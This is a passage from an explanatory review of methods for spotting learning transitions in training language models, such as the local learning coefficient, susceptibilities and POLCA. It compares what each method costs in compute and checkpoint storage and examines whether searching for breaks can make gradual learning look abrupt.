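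The method may also be less useful for large models. The coefficient is one number for the whole model, so many small, overlapping transitions could produce a smooth curve, as they do in the average loss. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes to stand out. Barez and colleagues write that researchers have mostly matched the coefficient to known events after training, and that nobody has yet used it to predict a transition.

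### Which tokens and heads change together

The same kind of random walk can show which tokens depend on the same mechanism. If two tokens rely on one circuit, a step that damages it raises the loss on both, so their losses rise and fall together during the walk.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* applies this idea to induction heads. Each test sequence consisted of random tokens followed by a repeat of those tokens, and no two sequences shared any tokens. The losses on the repeated halves of different sequences should therefore be correlated mainly if the model uses a general copying mechanism. During training, this correlation jumped, peaked and then settled, while correlations involving the unrepeated halves stayed low. The scores of the heads that later became induction heads began to rise just before the jump.

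*Susceptibilities* add information about which parts of the model are involved. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, calculated them for each of the 16 attention heads in the model of Hoogland and colleagues:

χ = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ − L]

Here φ_C is the change in average loss when only the weights of head C vary, ℓ is the loss on one token and L is the average loss. A negative value means that changes to the head that raise the average loss tend to raise the loss on this token even more, which suggests that the head helps predict the token. Each token gets 16 values, one per head. UMAP, which places similar items close together, then turns these values into a map of tokens.

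At step 9,000, tokens that complete a repeated pair were mixed in with the others on the UMAP plot. By step 17,500 they had largely separated. UMAP can distort distances, but the share of these tokens' variance along the second principal component, which doesn't depend on UMAP, also rose over the same period, from 2.3% to 6.4%. Their average susceptibilities had begun to change slowly around step 2,000, long before the prefix-matching scores rose.

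The team also found a group in the map that they had not been looking for. It consists of spaces that follow other spaces, arranged roughly by how many spaces came before them. The model therefore seems to count spaces, though the team can't yet explain how. The group might be less prominent with another tokenizer, because theirs often treats spaces as separate tokens. The main features of the map were similar in four training runs.

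In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied susceptibilities to a slightly larger model, Pythia-14M. They grouped 780,000 tokens in context without relying on UMAP and found 510 interpretable clusters. Half of these matched features found by sparse autoencoders, a separate method for breaking a model's internal vectors into meaningful parts. The clusters also remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But these models were already trained, so the results don't show whether susceptibilities can detect transitions in models of that size.

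### Checkpoints and computation

The table compares what the methods need, using the settings of the studies above.

| Method | What researchers choose beforehand | Checkpoint spacing | Work per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on repeated random tokens | The pattern to test | None needed if run during training | Loss on a small test set |
| Principal components of per-token losses | A sample of text | 50 steps in the small 2022 models | Loss on 10,000 passages |
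| POLCA | A sample of text | 5 or 20 steps for addition, 200 for English | Slope of each token's loss in every direction |
| Local learning coefficient | Settings for the random walk | Close enough to locate level stretches | 20 walks of 200 steps |
| Influence between tokens | Groups of tokens to compare | 100 steps | 4 walks of 200 steps in the main Pythia experiments |
| Susceptibilities | Parts of the model to examine | Maps at four points in training | An estimate for every token and head |

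The POLCA paper gives the spacing for addition as 20 steps in the text and 5 in a table.

Computing principal components takes little computation even for a large model. The 10,000 passages contain about 5 million tokens, so evaluating one checkpoint on them would take roughly a tenth of the computation of a training step with 16.8 million tokens. The main obstacle is the lack of early checkpoints. The influence study had the same problem with Pythia. Its public checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 10,000 were too far apart, so the study had to retrain the 14-million-parameter model and save it every 100 steps.

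The local learning coefficient takes much more compute to estimate. Estimating it throughout the training of the 3-million-parameter model took about 200 hours on an A100 graphics processor, or about 2 hours on Google's TPU chips with fewer random walks. Hoogland and colleagues report that the compute needed seems to grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If the same settings still worked, a model with 3 billion parameters would then need about 200,000 A100 hours, or 2,000 TPU hours with fewer random walks. Influence and susceptibilities rely on similar random walks, so they would probably also take a lot of compute at that size.

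Storage is also a problem for POLCA. For the 32-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model, saving a 70-gigabyte checkpoint every 20 steps for 10,000 steps would require 35 terabytes. Each direction also contains as many numbers as the model has weights. Because POLCA uses directions from late in training to analyse earlier changes, researchers can't complete the analysis while the run is in progress. Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest using directions that take less computation, but saving fewer checkpoints would still weaken the signal.

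### When a method searches for breaks

A method that searches for breaks may find them even in gradual learning. POLCA locates a breakthrough with the formula of Chen and colleagues, which finds the step where a curve's slope changes most. Every curve has such a step, even a straight line with some noise. If the curves were pure noise, the formula would pick a random step, which would usually fall after step 1,000 because 90% of the steps in the addition run do.

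Averaging over a cluster can also be misleading. In a hypothetical cluster where 85% of tokens had their largest change at step 500 and the rest at step 5,000, the average would be step 1,175, and the cluster would count as having a hidden breakthrough. The formula as printed also selects the largest *increase* in slope. On a falling loss curve, that is the end of a drop instead of the start, so breakthroughs appear later than they should.

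The comparison with ordinary loss curves doesn't resolve this. The team chose step 1,000 because the loss had flattened by then, so it is unsurprising that the curves had no later breakthroughs.

A better control is to run the same search with random directions. Only 3.1% of the resulting clusters had a hidden breakthrough, compared with 35.5% for POLCA, so the search doesn't find late breaks everywhere. But a random direction probably mixes many skills, which would make its curves resemble the ordinary loss. The way POLCA chooses its directions may also favour late changes, a bias that random directions don't have. About 45 of its 50 directions came from checkpoints after step 1,000, where the loss curved strongly along them.

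The control also makes the purity result less impressive. The best cluster from random directions reached 90.2% purity, so most of the improvement over ordinary loss curves doesn't depend on POLCA's choice of directions. Part of that improvement may come from picking the best of many clusters. The team also chose the clustering settings that worked best on the addition task, so addition is not an independent test of those settings.

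The English experiment has no comparison with random directions. After the team removed four of the 30 directions, 22 of the remaining 26 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical label. A cluster received a label if one or two parts of speech covered 70% of its tokens at one of four positions. Some clusters might meet this condition by chance, especially for common parts of speech. Labelling random groups of tokens the same way would show how often this happens.

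The choice of measure can also make gradual progress look abrupt. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a small model to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. They found a sharp change in its vocabulary that the loss curve did not show. One of their measures was the number of correctly spelled words, and a word is correct only if every letter is. If the chance of getting each letter right rises from 80% to 95%, the chance of getting a five-letter word right rises from 33% to 77%, so part of the sharp change could come from the measure.

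The evidence from influence between tokens is stronger because the low correlations for unrepeated text give a direct comparison. The team also tested whether the measure could identify when a model was ready to learn induction. They trained several copies of a 3-million-parameter transformer with the same initial weights and data order. For each copy, they gave tokens in repeated patterns four times their normal weight during a different 500-step window.

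Without the extra weight, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. Extra weight from step 4,000 or 5,000, when the correlation between these tokens was rising quickly, made the heads form as early as step 5,000. Extra weight near the start of training delayed the heads or prevented them from forming stably. The benefit of extra weight shortly before the heads form is unsurprising, but the harm from early weight is harder to explain unless what the model can learn changes during training. Each window had only one run, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

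None of these studies tests its whole procedure on simulated models that learn gradually but have realistic noise. Such a test would show how many false breaks each method reports. Researchers could also choose every setting using one training run, predict when particular groups of tokens will improve in a second run with a new seed, and only then look at the results.
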